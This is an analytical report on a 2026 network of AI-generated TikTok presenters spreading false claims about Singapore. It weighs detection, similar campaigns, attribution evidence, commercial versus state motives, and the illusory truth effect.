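People are bad at recognising deepfakes. Cole cites a meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues that pooled the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 55.54 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. Accuracy for video alone was about 57 per cent, but the margin of error included 50 per cent, so people may have done no better than guessing.

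Participants in such experiments usually know that some items are fake and look for faults. People scrolling through TikTok have less reason to look, and many of the experiments used cruder fakes than today's. Both points suggest that ordinary viewers now do worse than 57 per cent. The network's presenters had stiff heads and mistimed lips, which may have made them easier to spot than the best current fakes, but only for viewers who were watching the mouth.

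Software does better in some tests, but its accuracy drops on unfamiliar material. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that Facebook ran in 2019 and 2020, the best model identified about 65 per cent of previously unseen videos correctly. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since. A more recent test set, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, consists of material that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower on its videos than on earlier test sets, and 48 per cent lower on its audio. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. TikTok's own automated systems caught 35 to 45 per cent of AI-generated content in late 2025, according to Cole.

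Detectors are still useful when an analyst can spend time on one case. In September 2026, TikTok removed a post with AI-generated images of Singaporeans missing in the Nepal floods. *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods* (Sun, 2026) reports that HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's home affairs ministry, had used AI detection in that case.

Advice about visible flaws goes out of date quickly. Farid told DW that what he recommends today "might not be relevant in six months". It can also mislead viewers about real people, since a beauty filter can smooth a real woman's face and a poor connection can put her lips out of sync with her voice. Even correctly identifying a video as AI-generated may not help much in identifying disinformation. Cole cites an estimate by Kapwing, a video-editing company, that roughly 60 per cent of TikTok videos are now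 AI-generated, and most of those presumably have nothing to do with disinformation.

The experts Thairath Online cites recommend looking for messages that recur across accounts and for claims that no credible news source supports. A viewer can do some of this by opening an account's other videos or searching for a distinctive sentence from the script. These checks work because the makers reused their material. For a few more cents per video, the makers could reword every script with a language model and give each account its own face and voice, which would remove most of the signs CNA found.

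## Similar campaigns in Singapore and elsewhere

In 2026 journalists investigated at least six batches of false or misleading posts about Singapore, including the TikTok network. CNA investigated five, and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, investigated the sixth. Some posts repeat the TikTok presenters' stories almost exactly, while others flatter Singapore or are more about another country's politics.

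### The videos about Lawrence Wong

CNA's February report covered Chinese-language YouTube videos about Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. Its reporters spent three weeks analysing nearly 300 videos from more than 30 channels, and seven in ten attacked Wong, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*, which carried CNA's text. Malay Mail mentions clips claiming that Wong's predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to remove him from office. Others predicted that Singapore's economy would collapse because of competition from a Chinese port, much as the TikTok presenters did with Hainan. The videos also contradicted one another, with some calling Singapore an American pawn and others accusing it of betraying the United States.

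The videos had a computer-generated Mandarin voice and subtitles in traditional Chinese characters. Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters, while Singapore and mainland China use simplified ones, so Singaporeans may not have been the main audience. The subtitles are poor evidence of where the makers lived, because software can instantly convert one script to the other.

The makers also loaded the videos with hashtags naming Singapore or Wong, a tactic known as search engine "poisoning". YouTube matches searches partly against the words attached to each video. If 30 channels attach Wong's name in Chinese to their uploads, a search for it may return a page of fabricated videos, particularly when few real news outlets have posted about him in Chinese that day. The tactic depends on people already looking for news about Singapore, whereas TikTok's feed can show videos to people who aren't.

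YouTube told CNA that it terminated the channels, but new videos quickly replaced the deleted ones. In March Fadli Fawzi, a member of parliament, asked about a video from 17 January that called Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion". In its reply, MDDI (2026) described a large volume of AI-generated videos with fabricated claims. The government left the matter to YouTube and issued no correction order, as The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) reports.

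The same channels also posted about other world leaders. Singapore may have been one of their many topics, but a study that collects only videos about Singapore can't show what share of their output those videos made up.

### The "ungrateful" clips

On 12 May the South China Morning Post reported on Chinese-language clips in which different speakers berated Singapore for its treatment of China and for siding with the United States. At least 40 had circulated on Douyin, WeChat and similar platforms since April, according to Ground News' *Deepfake videos accusing Singapore of favouring the US over China spread online* (2026). The speakers used almost exactly the same words. PulseAugur's *AI deepfakes target Singapore in pro-China disinformation campaign*, a machine-written summary of the newspaper's report, adds that experts thought the clips were probably deepfakes and that platforms had flagged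 some as AI-generated.

The identical scripts don't prove that the speakers were fake, because users of short-video apps often recite a popular text to camera, and a producer can hire people to read one. A platform's AI flag is better evidence, but only for the clips that have one.

These clips probably had a different audience from the TikTok network's. Douyin serves mainland China, where viewers cannot vote in Singapore and have little to do with its government. A clip that scolds a small country for ingratitude may simply please Chinese viewers who already feel that way. But relatives in China could also have sent the clips over WeChat to Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia, many of whom use it to keep in touch with family and business contacts.

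### The fake Jack Ma

Two weeks after its TikTok investigation, CNA reported that YouTube channels were using the likeness of Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, to talk about Singapore. CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) describes videos that mixed praise with falsehoods and had drawn more than a million views. According to NUS School of Computing, Channel 8 had already covered deepfakes of Ma about Singapore on 21 April, three months earlier.

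CNA's headline puts the number of videos at about 260. NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, a notice on the National University of Singapore's website, repeats that headline but refers to "over 300" videos in its text. CNA may have collected more than 300 fake Ma videos and found falsehoods about Singapore in 260 of them. The proportion was similar in its TikTok investigation, which collected about 550 videos and found 500 of them misleading. But the notice applies the larger number to videos that spread falsehoods about Singapore, so NUS Computing may have misread CNA's figures or used a different count. The 260 figure is safer because it comes from CNA itself.

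Unlike the unnamed women on TikTok, Ma is well known, and a viewer who knows nothing about ports may still trust a billionaire's opinion of an economy. His fame also makes the videos easier to check, because a real speech by him about Singapore would be news. He has rarely spoken in public since criticising Chinese financial regulators in October 2020. Still, a viewer who suspects a fake may keep watching. Anthony Tung, the computer scientist who had explained the production process on Channel 8, said of CNA's findings that "detection does not equal rejection".

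The praise also makes the videos harder to classify. A Singaporean who hears Ma admire the country's schools or airport has little reason to object, and may not notice when the next sentence is false. The TikTok videos about Singapore's investment in China similarly followed a flattering statistic with a conclusion it didn't support.

### Indonesia's markets and a secret meeting

The October posts drew the most views. In *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026), CNA counted close to 400 posts with nearly 12 million views. Some blamed Singapore for a steep fall in Indonesia's stock market. Others claimed that a secret meeting took place on 18 October at the Jakarta residence of Singapore's ambassador, Kwok Fook Seng. CNA's *‘Clearly disinformation’* (2026) names the supposed guests as Dino Patti Djalal, a former Indonesian deputy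 foreign minister, and Saiful Mujani, a political science professor.

*Dino Patti Bantah Temui Dubes Singapura* (CNN Indonesia, 2026) reports that Dino denied the meeting on 25 October and joked about inviting the ambassador for a meal. Saiful and the embassy also denied it. *Singapore embassy rejects claims of meeting with Indonesian figures, says it’s ‘disinformation’* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that the embassy planned to work with Indonesia's communications ministry on the false claims.

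The story about the markets followed a claim that Singapore was waging a "fiscal war" on Indonesia. Black Dot Research's *Is Singapore the mastermind behind the weakening of the Indonesian rupiah?* examined that claim. Indonesia had announced that it would route commodity exports through a state-controlled body, which could take some business from traders and financiers in Singapore. The two countries' commercial interests did conflict, but there was no sign of a fiscal war. In June Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, went to Jakarta for talks that produced six commercial agreements.

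CNA looked for links between the accounts, as it had on TikTok. EconoTimes' *Singapore Cites Open Economy, Connectivity as Risks for Foreign Interference* (2026) reports that accounts posted similar images and wording in quick succession, and that some profiles were created on the same day. CNA took this as a sign of coordination but did not identify an operator. It said the patterns did not show that one person controlled the accounts.

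EconoTimes reports that only about 2 per cent of the posts in one TikTok network concerned the secret meeting. The others dealt with Indonesian government programmes and domestic politics. Experts whom CNA consulted thought the purpose might be to weaken criticism and consolidate support within Indonesia. A commentator who seems to take advice from a foreign ambassador is easier to dismiss, and almost any foreign ambassador would serve that purpose. A researcher who searched only for posts about Singapore would therefore see a campaign against Singapore and miss that these posts were a small part of an Indonesian campaign.

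The table sets the four cases beside the TikTok network. A dash marks a missing total.

| Case, 2026 | Platform | Language | Posts | Views | Views per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Wong, February | YouTube | Mandarin | nearly 300 | "millions" | at least 6,700 |
| "Ungrateful", May | Douyin, WeChat | Chinese | at least 40 | – | – |
| TikTok network, July | TikTok | Mandarin | about 550 | over 3 million | 5,500 to 6,000 |
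| Jack Ma, July | YouTube | presumably Mandarin | about 260 | over 1 million | about 3,800 |
| Indonesia, October | Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X, Facebook | presumably Indonesian | nearly 400 | nearly 12 million | about 30,000 |

The Indonesian posts averaged at least five times as many views as the TikTok network's videos. Indonesia's population of about 285 million surely explains part of the difference, and the way platforms count views may explain some of the rest. X, for example, counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls straight past. The 12 million views combine figures from five platforms, so each Indonesian post did not necessarily get five times the attention. The total for the Wong videos may also include automated views.

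### Poland and Taiwan

The case that looks most like the network CNA investigated comes from Poland. In December 2025, TikTok videos showed young women in patriotic dress urging Poland to leave the European Union. The videos were apparently AI-generated and spread widely late that month, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1381*, which draws on a Politico report. The database doesn't give the number of videos, accounts or views, so it can't be used to compare the scale of the two cases.

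The Polish presenters made a specific request that voters could act on in Poland's 2027 parliamentary election. Most of the known claims in the TikTok network's videos came with no such request. Poland's junior digital minister told Politico that the Polish videos were a deliberate test of how that election could be influenced. The minister may be right, but the claim would be hard to disprove because almost any small campaign in a democracy comes before some election. The minister asked the European Commission to examine whether TikTok had complied with the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. TikTok said it had removed content that broke its rules.

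Political campaigns had used AI-generated presenters by February 2023, when the US research firm Graphika described two such newsreaders in videos that promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. One, a man called Alex, criticised American inaction on gun violence, and the other, a woman, spoke about the importance of cooperation between China and the United States. Jack Stubbs of Graphika said it was the first time the firm had seen a state-aligned operation use AI video of an invented person for deceptive political content, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *AI deepfake news anchors found in pro-China footage on social media* (2023).

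Microsoft's threat analysts reported that a group linked to the Chinese state had used AI-generated news anchors to target Lai Ching-te, who won Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024. The anchors, made with ByteDance's video-editing app CapCut, spread claims about his private life. Microsoft's researchers could name the group because they had followed its accounts across many platforms for years and did not have to rely on the look of the anchors alone. The TikTok network has no comparable published history.

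CNA's July report mentions a more recent Taiwanese case, from June 2026, in which a network of fake female dating profiles pushed propaganda ahead of local elections in November. Like the TikTok accounts, the network used invented women to attract attention, but dating profiles also invite private conversation, which a TikTok presenter can't offer. A few long conversations might matter more to such an operation than thousands of views. Outsiders wouldn't see those conversations, so the number of posts would be a poor measure of the operation's size.

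Some Mandarin videos use the same methods to flatter their subject. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Artificial Applause* describes AI-generated YouTube videos in which foreign officials praise Taiwan. In one of the earliest, an invented EU official, whose name is roughly Jacob van der Linden in English, told a United Nations conference that Taiwan would join the UN and might become a permanent member of the Security Council. The video appeared in April, as the tariff war between the United States and China began. Vivian Balakrishnan's supposed plea over the shipping route was also an invented diplomatic scene, but it humiliated Singapore.

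### Hooks, scripts and replacements

The most common feature of these cases is their use of real news. The TikTok presenters used Hainan's free trade port, the Indonesian posts used a falling stock market, and the Taiwanese videos used a tariff war. News events give people a reason to search for the subject and give the makers a steady supply of topics, so they can reuse a template such as "Singapore is finished" with each new headline.

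Fewer of the cases used several speakers with one script. The TikTok network and the "ungrateful" clips did, and viewers of either could easily mistake the repetition for agreement among strangers. The fake Ma videos instead used one famous face for a series of talks, and the Wong videos relied on voice-overs. AI-generated women were only one of several methods, so a platform that could recognise all of them would still have missed most of the campaigns that CNA investigated in 2026.

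The clearest example of channels being replaced is the Wong case, where new videos appeared soon after channels closed. Replacement also affects the counts in the table. CNA counted what its reporters could find at the time, and a campaign that loses and replaces channels every week may have posted far more than is still visible. A larger count may simply mean that a platform deleted posts more slowly.

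### Why resemblance does not prove a common operator

The Wong videos and the TikTok network both used AI to spread predictions in Mandarin that Singapore's port would be ruined. These similarities would be useful evidence that the same people made both only if unrelated makers were unlikely to produce them.

Some invented numbers show why a shared voice recording could be stronger evidence of a common operator than a shared story. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10 per cent chance that one operator was behind both campaigns, or odds of 1 to 9. If a common operator would reuse the port story 90 per cent of the time, and two unrelated makers of Mandarin videos about Singapore would both use it 60 per cent of the time, the match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the chance rises only to about 14 per cent. If both campaigns instead contain the same voice recording, and a common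 operator would leave such a match 30 per cent of the time but unrelated makers only 1 per cent of the time, the odds rise thirtyfold and the chance becomes about 77 per cent. The second result assumes that copying is rare, which may not be true on these platforms.

CNA's *Distorted ‘facts’, personal attacks*, published on 30 November 2026, covers more than 180 videos from CTi News, a Taiwanese broadcaster. The videos recycled inaccurate or unsubstantiated claims from Chinese social media or twisted real events. CTi is a known company with its own studio and staff, but if it and an anonymous TikTok account make the same false claim about Singapore, both most likely found it on the Chinese internet.

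Campaigns can look even more alike when they use the same software. In early 2023 avatars from one British company, Synthesia, appeared in the videos that Graphika had described, in clips supporting Burkina Faso's military rulers and in a fake English-language news programme that praised Venezuela's economy. A subscription to Synthesia was enough to explain the likeness, so it was not evidence that a single propaganda service was working for three governments.

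Different operators can also hire the same people. In Indonesia, paid commentators known as "buzzers" amplify political messages online, and they could work for two unrelated clients. The Lowy Institute's *Foreign interference and Indonesia's buzzer networks* finds that attribution remains elusive even with new data from X. Profit also gives independent creators a reason to make similar content. *Inside China's traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan* (Kok and Yew, 2026) describes creators who see sensational stories about foreign countries as low-risk and high-reward. If a story about Singapore's collapse does well for one of them, others will make their own versions.

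A single operator with a little money could also run two campaigns that look unrelated, one with Jack Ma's face on YouTube and another with unknown women on TikTok.

### Which campaigns reporters find

CNA's *Why Singapore is a prime target for disinformation campaigns* (2026) presents the Indonesian affair as the latest of several cases. Several cases in one year suggest a persistent problem, but they can't establish that Singapore attracts more campaigns than other countries, because CNA's verification team concentrates on operations that target Singapore. A team in Jakarta that concentrated on Indonesia might well conclude that Indonesia was the prime target. Taiwan comes up often partly because several organisations there look for such campaigns all the time.

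The cases also can't show that campaigns are becoming more common. CNA's team is new, and a newsroom that starts looking for campaigns will find more of them even if their number hasn't changed.

Reporters are also more likely to find careless operators. For example, if 20 campaigns reused their scripts and another 20 reworded them for every account, reporters might uncover half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. They would then know of ten campaigns with reused scripts and two without, so reused scripts would appear in 83 per cent of known cases but only half of all campaigns. Some features that seem typical of these operations, including the identical wording, may be common only among the ones that get caught.

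Other campaigns go unreported for more ordinary reasons. Reporters can search public posts on YouTube and TikTok but not private WhatsApp chats, which more Singaporeans use for news. They may lack colleagues who read Tamil or Burmese. Editors are unlikely to cover a campaign that reached 200 people, so the known campaigns make the typical one look more successful than it is. A newsroom looking for attacks on Singapore also has less reason to collect fakes that only praise it, although the same producers may be making both.

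## Who made the videos and why

As of early December 2026, neither CNA nor TikTok nor the government of either country appears to have named the people behind the 30 accounts. In November, CNA published an explainer that again discussed who spreads such claims.

TikTok closed two accounts that CNA had sent it as examples. Thairath Online reports that TikTok cited its policies on deceptive behaviour, which cover manipulative operations, impersonation, spam and fake reviews. Either a propaganda office or a vitamin seller could break those rules, so the closures do not show which kind of operator TikTok thought was running the accounts.

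### An operation for Beijing

The best argument that the network served Beijing is that its stories portray Singapore's fortunes as dependent on China. The videos about Malaysia give ethnic Chinese Malaysians a reason to resent their government. Both kinds of story could be useful to a government that wants more influence in Southeast Asia.

Saifuddin Ahmed, the communication researcher, told CNA that the goal appeared to be eroding trust and fracturing social cohesion. In his view, people who distrust their government's account become easier for outsiders to influence over time. An operation with that goal could aim to make viewers a little more doubtful of their ministers before the next dispute with Beijing, and would not need them to act now. That would explain why most of the known videos, unlike the Polish ones, did not ask viewers to do anything.

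The experts CNA consulted also thought the videos might be meant for Mandarin speakers around the world. Saifuddin saw strategic value in shaping how investors perceive the stability and political orientation of Singapore and Malaysia. Professional fund managers presumably don't get their information about ports from TikTok, but hearing the same story from several apparently unconnected women might deter the owner of a small trading firm in Jakarta or Vancouver from renting a warehouse in Johor.

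Using invented people to reach the diaspora has a recent precedent. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team wrote mainly for Americans but also targeted Chinese people overseas. Its members posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and tried to harass Chinese dissidents. So Chinese officials probably pay for this kind of work.

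The contradictions in the TikTok videos are harder to explain as part of a campaign to frighten investors away from Singapore. Such a campaign would be unlikely to also present Singapore as a model for other countries, although a careless contractor paid per video might.

The Malaysian videos could also cause trouble for Beijing, which has courted Malay-led governments in Kuala Lumpur for decades. In 2015 China's ambassador, Huang Huikang, visited the city's Chinatown shortly before a planned pro-Malay rally and spoke against racial discrimination. Malaysia's foreign ministry called him in to explain. The episode makes it less obvious that Beijing would want to stir up this quarrel, but it doesn't rule out a Chinese state role, because an anonymous TikTok account avoids that kind of diplomatic embarrassment.

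China denies running such operations. Its officials usually say that China does not interfere in other countries' internal affairs, opposes disinformation and is often a victim of it. In September 2024, after Graphika reported on accounts that posed as American voters, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the findings as prejudiced and said China had no intention of interfering in the US election. No Chinese official seems to have commented on CNA's TikTok findings. Beijing would probably deny involvement whether or not it was responsible, so its denials are weak evidence, but the accuser still has to show a connection.

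### The economics of hoax news

People can publish false political news to make money. In 2016, young people in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, ran more than 100 websites supporting Donald Trump, mostly for the advertising revenue. Several told reporters that they did not care who won the election. They had tried other subjects, but pro-Trump stories drew more American readers.

Hoax accounts avoid the expense of reporting. A reporter may need a day to establish why ExxonMobil is closing a plant, while a language model can write in seconds that the closure proves Singapore's decline. The false version could well attract more viewers. People who repost a Chinese creator's work on TikTok don't even need to write a script.

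However, TikTok itself would have paid the network very little. In 2025 its main programme for paying creators was open in only a handful of countries, not including Singapore or Malaysia, and required 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. The network's accounts each averaged about 100,000 views over nine months, or about 11,000 a month. Creators commonly report earning between US$0.40 and US$1 per thousand views, so even if all 3 million of the network's views had qualified, the 30 accounts together would have earned between US$1,200 and US$3,000.

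Sales could bring in as much with far fewer conditions. If one view in 10,000 led to a purchase and the seller earned a US$5 commission on each, the network would have made 300 sales and earned US$1,500. If each of the 550 videos took 15 minutes to make and post, the work would have taken about 138 hours, so the operator would have earned roughly US$11 an hour before the small cost of software. That is a low wage in Singapore but a decent one in much of China or Malaysia. If one view in 1,000 led to a purchase, the income would be ten times higher.

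Nobody seems to have reported any sales, and Thairath Online's summary of CNA's findings mentions no products, shop links or requests for money. The accounts might still have been run for profit, collecting followers first, either to sell to them later or to sell the accounts themselves. But eighteen videos per account in nine months is slow for that purpose, since each video costs a few cents and a business would normally post several a day.

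The slow pace is just as odd for a well-funded political campaign. Perhaps each account was active for only a few weeks, or CNA collected only some of the operators' posts.

### Work for hire

A business can also sell its audience, or its skill at reaching one, to a client with a political aim. The team with provincial clients that OpenAI described is one example. Such work is both commercial and political, because the contractor and the client have different motives.

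*Networks of Inauthentic News Sites and the Risk of Hostile Information Campaigns* (Ang and Leong, 2024) traced the fake news sites zaobaodaily and malaydaily, along with three others, to Shanghai Haixun, a public relations company. The sites shared an internet address, and some of their pictures came from a server registered to the company. Shanghai Haixun sells packages that place customers' press releases on such sites, including one package for Southeast Asia. On the Malaysian site, 64 per cent of the articles were commercial, and others were political stories from Chinese sources.

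Ang and Leong concluded that this mixture made it difficult to determine whether the sites were meant to influence opinion, promote businesses or both. The company could have a commercial reason to copy Chinese news, which costs nothing and makes a page of press releases look like a newspaper. It could also have a political reason, if one of its customers is an official. The page would look the same either way. The American security firm Mandiant had earlier connected 72 sites to Shanghai Haixun, but it could establish only that a pro-Beijing campaign had used the company's services and equipment, not how far the company itself was involved.

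The same arrangement exists where China has no apparent role. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes about 70 fake local news sites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Anthropic found that the politics varied with who was paying, though it could not confirm who the customers were. Many of the articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo supported the Congolese government, and someone who read only those would have thought the owners supported it too.

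In a Kenyan case from the same report, one person produced political posts in batches of 50 and used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands.

A contractor would explain both the reused material and why the TikTok network portrayed Singapore as thriving in some videos and doomed in others. But an unknown client could have wanted almost any video, so the explanation fits suspiciously easily. On the public evidence, a commercial producer, with or without a political client, seems at least as likely as a state agency doing the work itself. The evidence isn't good enough to give a useful probability for either.

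### The "Russian" women

The closest earlier case on TikTok involved sales. VOA's *On TikTok, AI-generated 'Russian' women deliver pro-China messages with sales pitch* (2024) reports an investigation with Doublethink Lab, a social media analytics firm. They found several accounts that had all appeared around July and August 2024. The same blonde woman appeared as Alina on one account and Lisa on another. Alina said she was a Russian living in Singapore. Lisa talked about the 75th anniversary of the founding of the People's Republic of China and said the United States was on the brink of bankruptcy.

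The videos began selling products once they had an audience. One said that China would always be Russia's "big brother" and then recommended a glucosamine supplement for joints.

The makers seem to have adapted an existing formula. Similar women on Chinese platforms often said they wanted to marry a Chinese man, but the versions for viewers overseas left that out. The hashtags included Singapore, Malaysia and "OverseasChinese". Wei-Ping Li, the Taiwanese fact-checker, thought the videos were for older people, and described a typical viewer as a 65-year-old whose friends share clips from TikTok or Douyin. The choice of a joint supplement as the product fits that audience and supports Li's view that the motive was probably sales, although she also said it was hard to tell.

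If VOA had found these accounts in their first weeks, it would have seen only AI-generated women praising China in Mandarin to viewers in Singapore and Malaysia, similar to what CNA saw two years later. A journalist who called it a state operation at that point would probably have been wrong.

However, the comparison does not establish that the network CNA investigated was a sales scheme. The accounts VOA reported on were selling products within about three months of appearing, while the network in CNA's investigation posted for nine months with no reported products. But individual accounts in that network may have been much younger than nine months, and their opening dates would show whether they had not yet reached the selling stage.

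### The anti-Indian posts

The second case involves 14 posts about Indians in Singapore that the government ordered platforms to block in June 2026. On 6 June, Edwin Tong, the law minister and second minister for home affairs, said the posts were probably organic and that there was no evidence at that point of a coordinated campaign by any government.

Tong also said that Singapore must act firmly when others seek to divide it (Devaraj, 2026). This is compatible with his other statement, since a person can want to divide a country without working for anybody. In July Goh Pei Ming, a junior home affairs minister, went slightly further than Tong, saying that there was no evidence of a coordinated campaign by any particular government or organisation, and that the content had probably originated on a platform based in China (CNA, *Goh Pei Ming on safeguards against online social media posts*,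 2026).

In an article carried by The Star, the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times examined five of the accounts involved. One was Singapore Fun House, a Chinese-language Facebook page with more than 86,000 followers. It began in November 2020 as a fan page for a Taiwanese actor, became the Malaysia Fun Facts Museum within a year and took its present name in June 2022. It would post celebrity gossip, then a claim that Indians were taking over Singapore, then a food review an hour later.

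The page sent readers to several similar-looking websites with different names. Their privacy policies all listed the same operator, Wubianjie, a digital marketing company from the Chinese city of Qinhuangdao. A Facebook group that shared news about Malaysia also linked to the company's sites.

The name changes look commercial. A business that earns money from clicks can offer the same followers a new subject whenever the old one stops getting views, while someone with a message about Singapore has no particular use for a Taiwanese actor's fans. The food reviews are presumably safer than the racial claims and do just as well.

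A political motive could also explain the same behaviour. According to The Star's article, foreign influence campaigns have used clickbait to gather followers before introducing divisive messages. In 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau said that Wubianjie posts on "soft topics" before trying to sway opinion. Taiwan's government is in a dispute with Beijing and may be quick to suspect its involvement, but Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the company controlled hundreds of Facebook pages and mixed Beijing's perspective into their content.

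None of this necessarily contradicts the ministers. Tong was talking about who created the offending material, while the reporters were talking mainly about who spread it. One Douyin video claiming that Indians were taking over Singapore had more than 66,000 likes, enough reason for a marketing company to want similar videos on its pages. Tong also spoke only five days after that video appeared, and "no evidence at present" does not rule out finding evidence later.

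The link to Wubianjie is incomplete. The privacy policies connect the company to the websites, and the Facebook page promoted those websites. But some Chinese-language content farms pay outsiders for each visitor they send, so the people who manage the page might be independent promoters rather than employees. Seven of the page's nine managers were in Hong Kong, one was in the United States, and the ninth's location was undisclosed.

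Individuals can also run accounts with AI-generated videos without a company or a government behind them. The reporters found such accounts on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, run by people from China who had been permanent residents of Singapore and once owned a clothing shop there. They used AI-generated videos to criticise the blocking of the posts as an attack on free expression. They may simply have believed what they were saying. In *Threat of influence operations in Singapore is undefined but ever present*, Fang (2026) considered both the origins and the motive of posts attacking Singaporean society hard to discern.

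### How much each kind of evidence can show

A video's message is the weakest evidence of who made it. Anyone who takes scripts from Douyin gets material that has already passed Chinese censorship, which removes most of what would offend Beijing. The scripts will therefore lean towards China even if the person who reposts them only wants to sell supplements. People also write propaganda without being told to. Anthropic describes a man in rural Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce false news, all of it in favour of the Awami League, which had lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid him.

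Language is slightly better evidence, because vocabulary differs by region. A taxi is usually *déshì* in Singapore and Malaysia, *chūzūchē* in mainland China and *jìchéngchē* in Taiwan. A script about Singapore that consistently used mainland words would suggest that its author learned Mandarin in China, or that a language model trained mostly on mainland text wrote it. It would not show who uploaded the video. Even a mainland author would be weak evidence of propaganda, because nearly all of mainland China's more than a billion people have no connection with it.

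Account data such as the device, internet address, phone number and login times can connect a video to the person who uploaded it. If TikTok found that all 30 accounts had used the same two phones, there would be little doubt that the same person or group controlled them. Location is less reliable. VOA's "Russian" accounts appeared to be operated from Singapore, but software that routes a connection through another country can easily create that impression. Even a true location identifies at most an office, which may belong to a contractor.

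The records of AI companies may show what the makers were trying to do, because operators who hide their identity from the public often explain their work to a chatbot to get useful help. Three Iranian operations that Anthropic uncovered used foreign phone numbers to conceal their location but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude. OpenAI learned about the Chinese company's methods partly from work reports that the company's staff had asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports discussed, among other things, how to keep backup accounts and stop Facebook from noticing that the accounts were connected.

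### Malaysia Pulse

In a Malaysian case, those records differed greatly from what the content suggested. In September 2026 Anthropic reported removing an account behind a commercial election-manipulation service aimed mainly at Malaysia. The service had about a thousand fake X accounts and a false news site called Malaysia Pulse. It used census data and millions of voter records to plan messages about race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators also fabricated intelligence files against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

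Malaysia Pulse republished articles from the Chinese state media outlets Xinhua and CGTN, and from Russian outlets such as Sputnik. It removed the original attribution and presented the articles as independent Malaysian reporting. A researcher who noticed only the copied articles could reasonably have suspected Beijing or Moscow.

Anthropic's records instead linked the service to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company sold access to what its documents called a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Koh (2026) reported the case for the Malaysian news site Malaysiakini in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds*.

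The operators used Claude to build the dashboards for running the fake accounts, so Anthropic could see their requests. One was for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. That would be a surprising request from a Chinese or Russian operation, and the state media articles may have been just free copy to fill the site. The request does not show that the prime minister or his staff knew about it. The operators also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

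These records identified a seller, but Anthropic named no paying customer, so the most important question, who the work was for, remained open. The dashboard figures came from the operators' own software, and a company that sells political influence has an incentive to exaggerate them. Anthropic also found no evidence that the material had spread into genuine communities.

### What would settle the question

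Payment records would be the best evidence of motive because they could identify the customer. A contract between a marketing company and a provincial propaganda office, with a fee and a list of subjects, would be much stronger evidence of an influence operation than any number of pro-China videos. Regular commissions from a supplement company would suggest a commercial motive. If the financial records showed both, the network would be working for both kinds of customer, and an investigator could compare how much each paid.

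Investigators would also have to show that the payment was for the videos. A marketing company might receive government money for a tourism campaign and make anti-Singapore clips on its own initiative. To rule that out, investigators would need the client's instructions, or at least an invoice for the accounts that posted the clips. They would also need TikTok's login records to show that the company controlled those accounts.

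TikTok could supply the login records and check whether the 30 accounts had received commissions through its own shop, which operates in Singapore and Malaysia. Contracts and bank transfers inside China would be much harder for outsiders to obtain. AI companies may have no records, because the makers could have run the software on their own computers. OpenAI reported that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that operators can run locally, and a cautious supplement seller could use the same models.

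## Whether such videos change what people believe

Nobody appears to have measured whether the network's videos changed any viewer's mind. Saifuddin Ahmed, the communication researcher, told CNA that "view counts tell you about reach, not about whether minds were actually changed". He also argued that repeating a claim across accounts makes it feel familiar and therefore plausible, whatever the quality of the video.

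His point about views follows from how TikTok counts them. Psychologists have been testing his claim about repetition for almost fifty years.

### How repetition makes a claim seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher and two colleagues demonstrated it in 1977. They gave American college students a list of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how confident they were that each was true. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the rest were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about the same.

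Repetition had the same effect whether the statements were true or false. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the effect, gives an example of each kind. The false one was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The other, which Hasher's team counted as true, was that when a man in Malaysia is jailed for being drunk, his wife is jailed too.

The usual explanation for why repetition makes a claim more believable is that people process a familiar statement more easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Another is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, such as Hainan and a decline at Singapore's port, so the claim later seems to fit what the person already knows.

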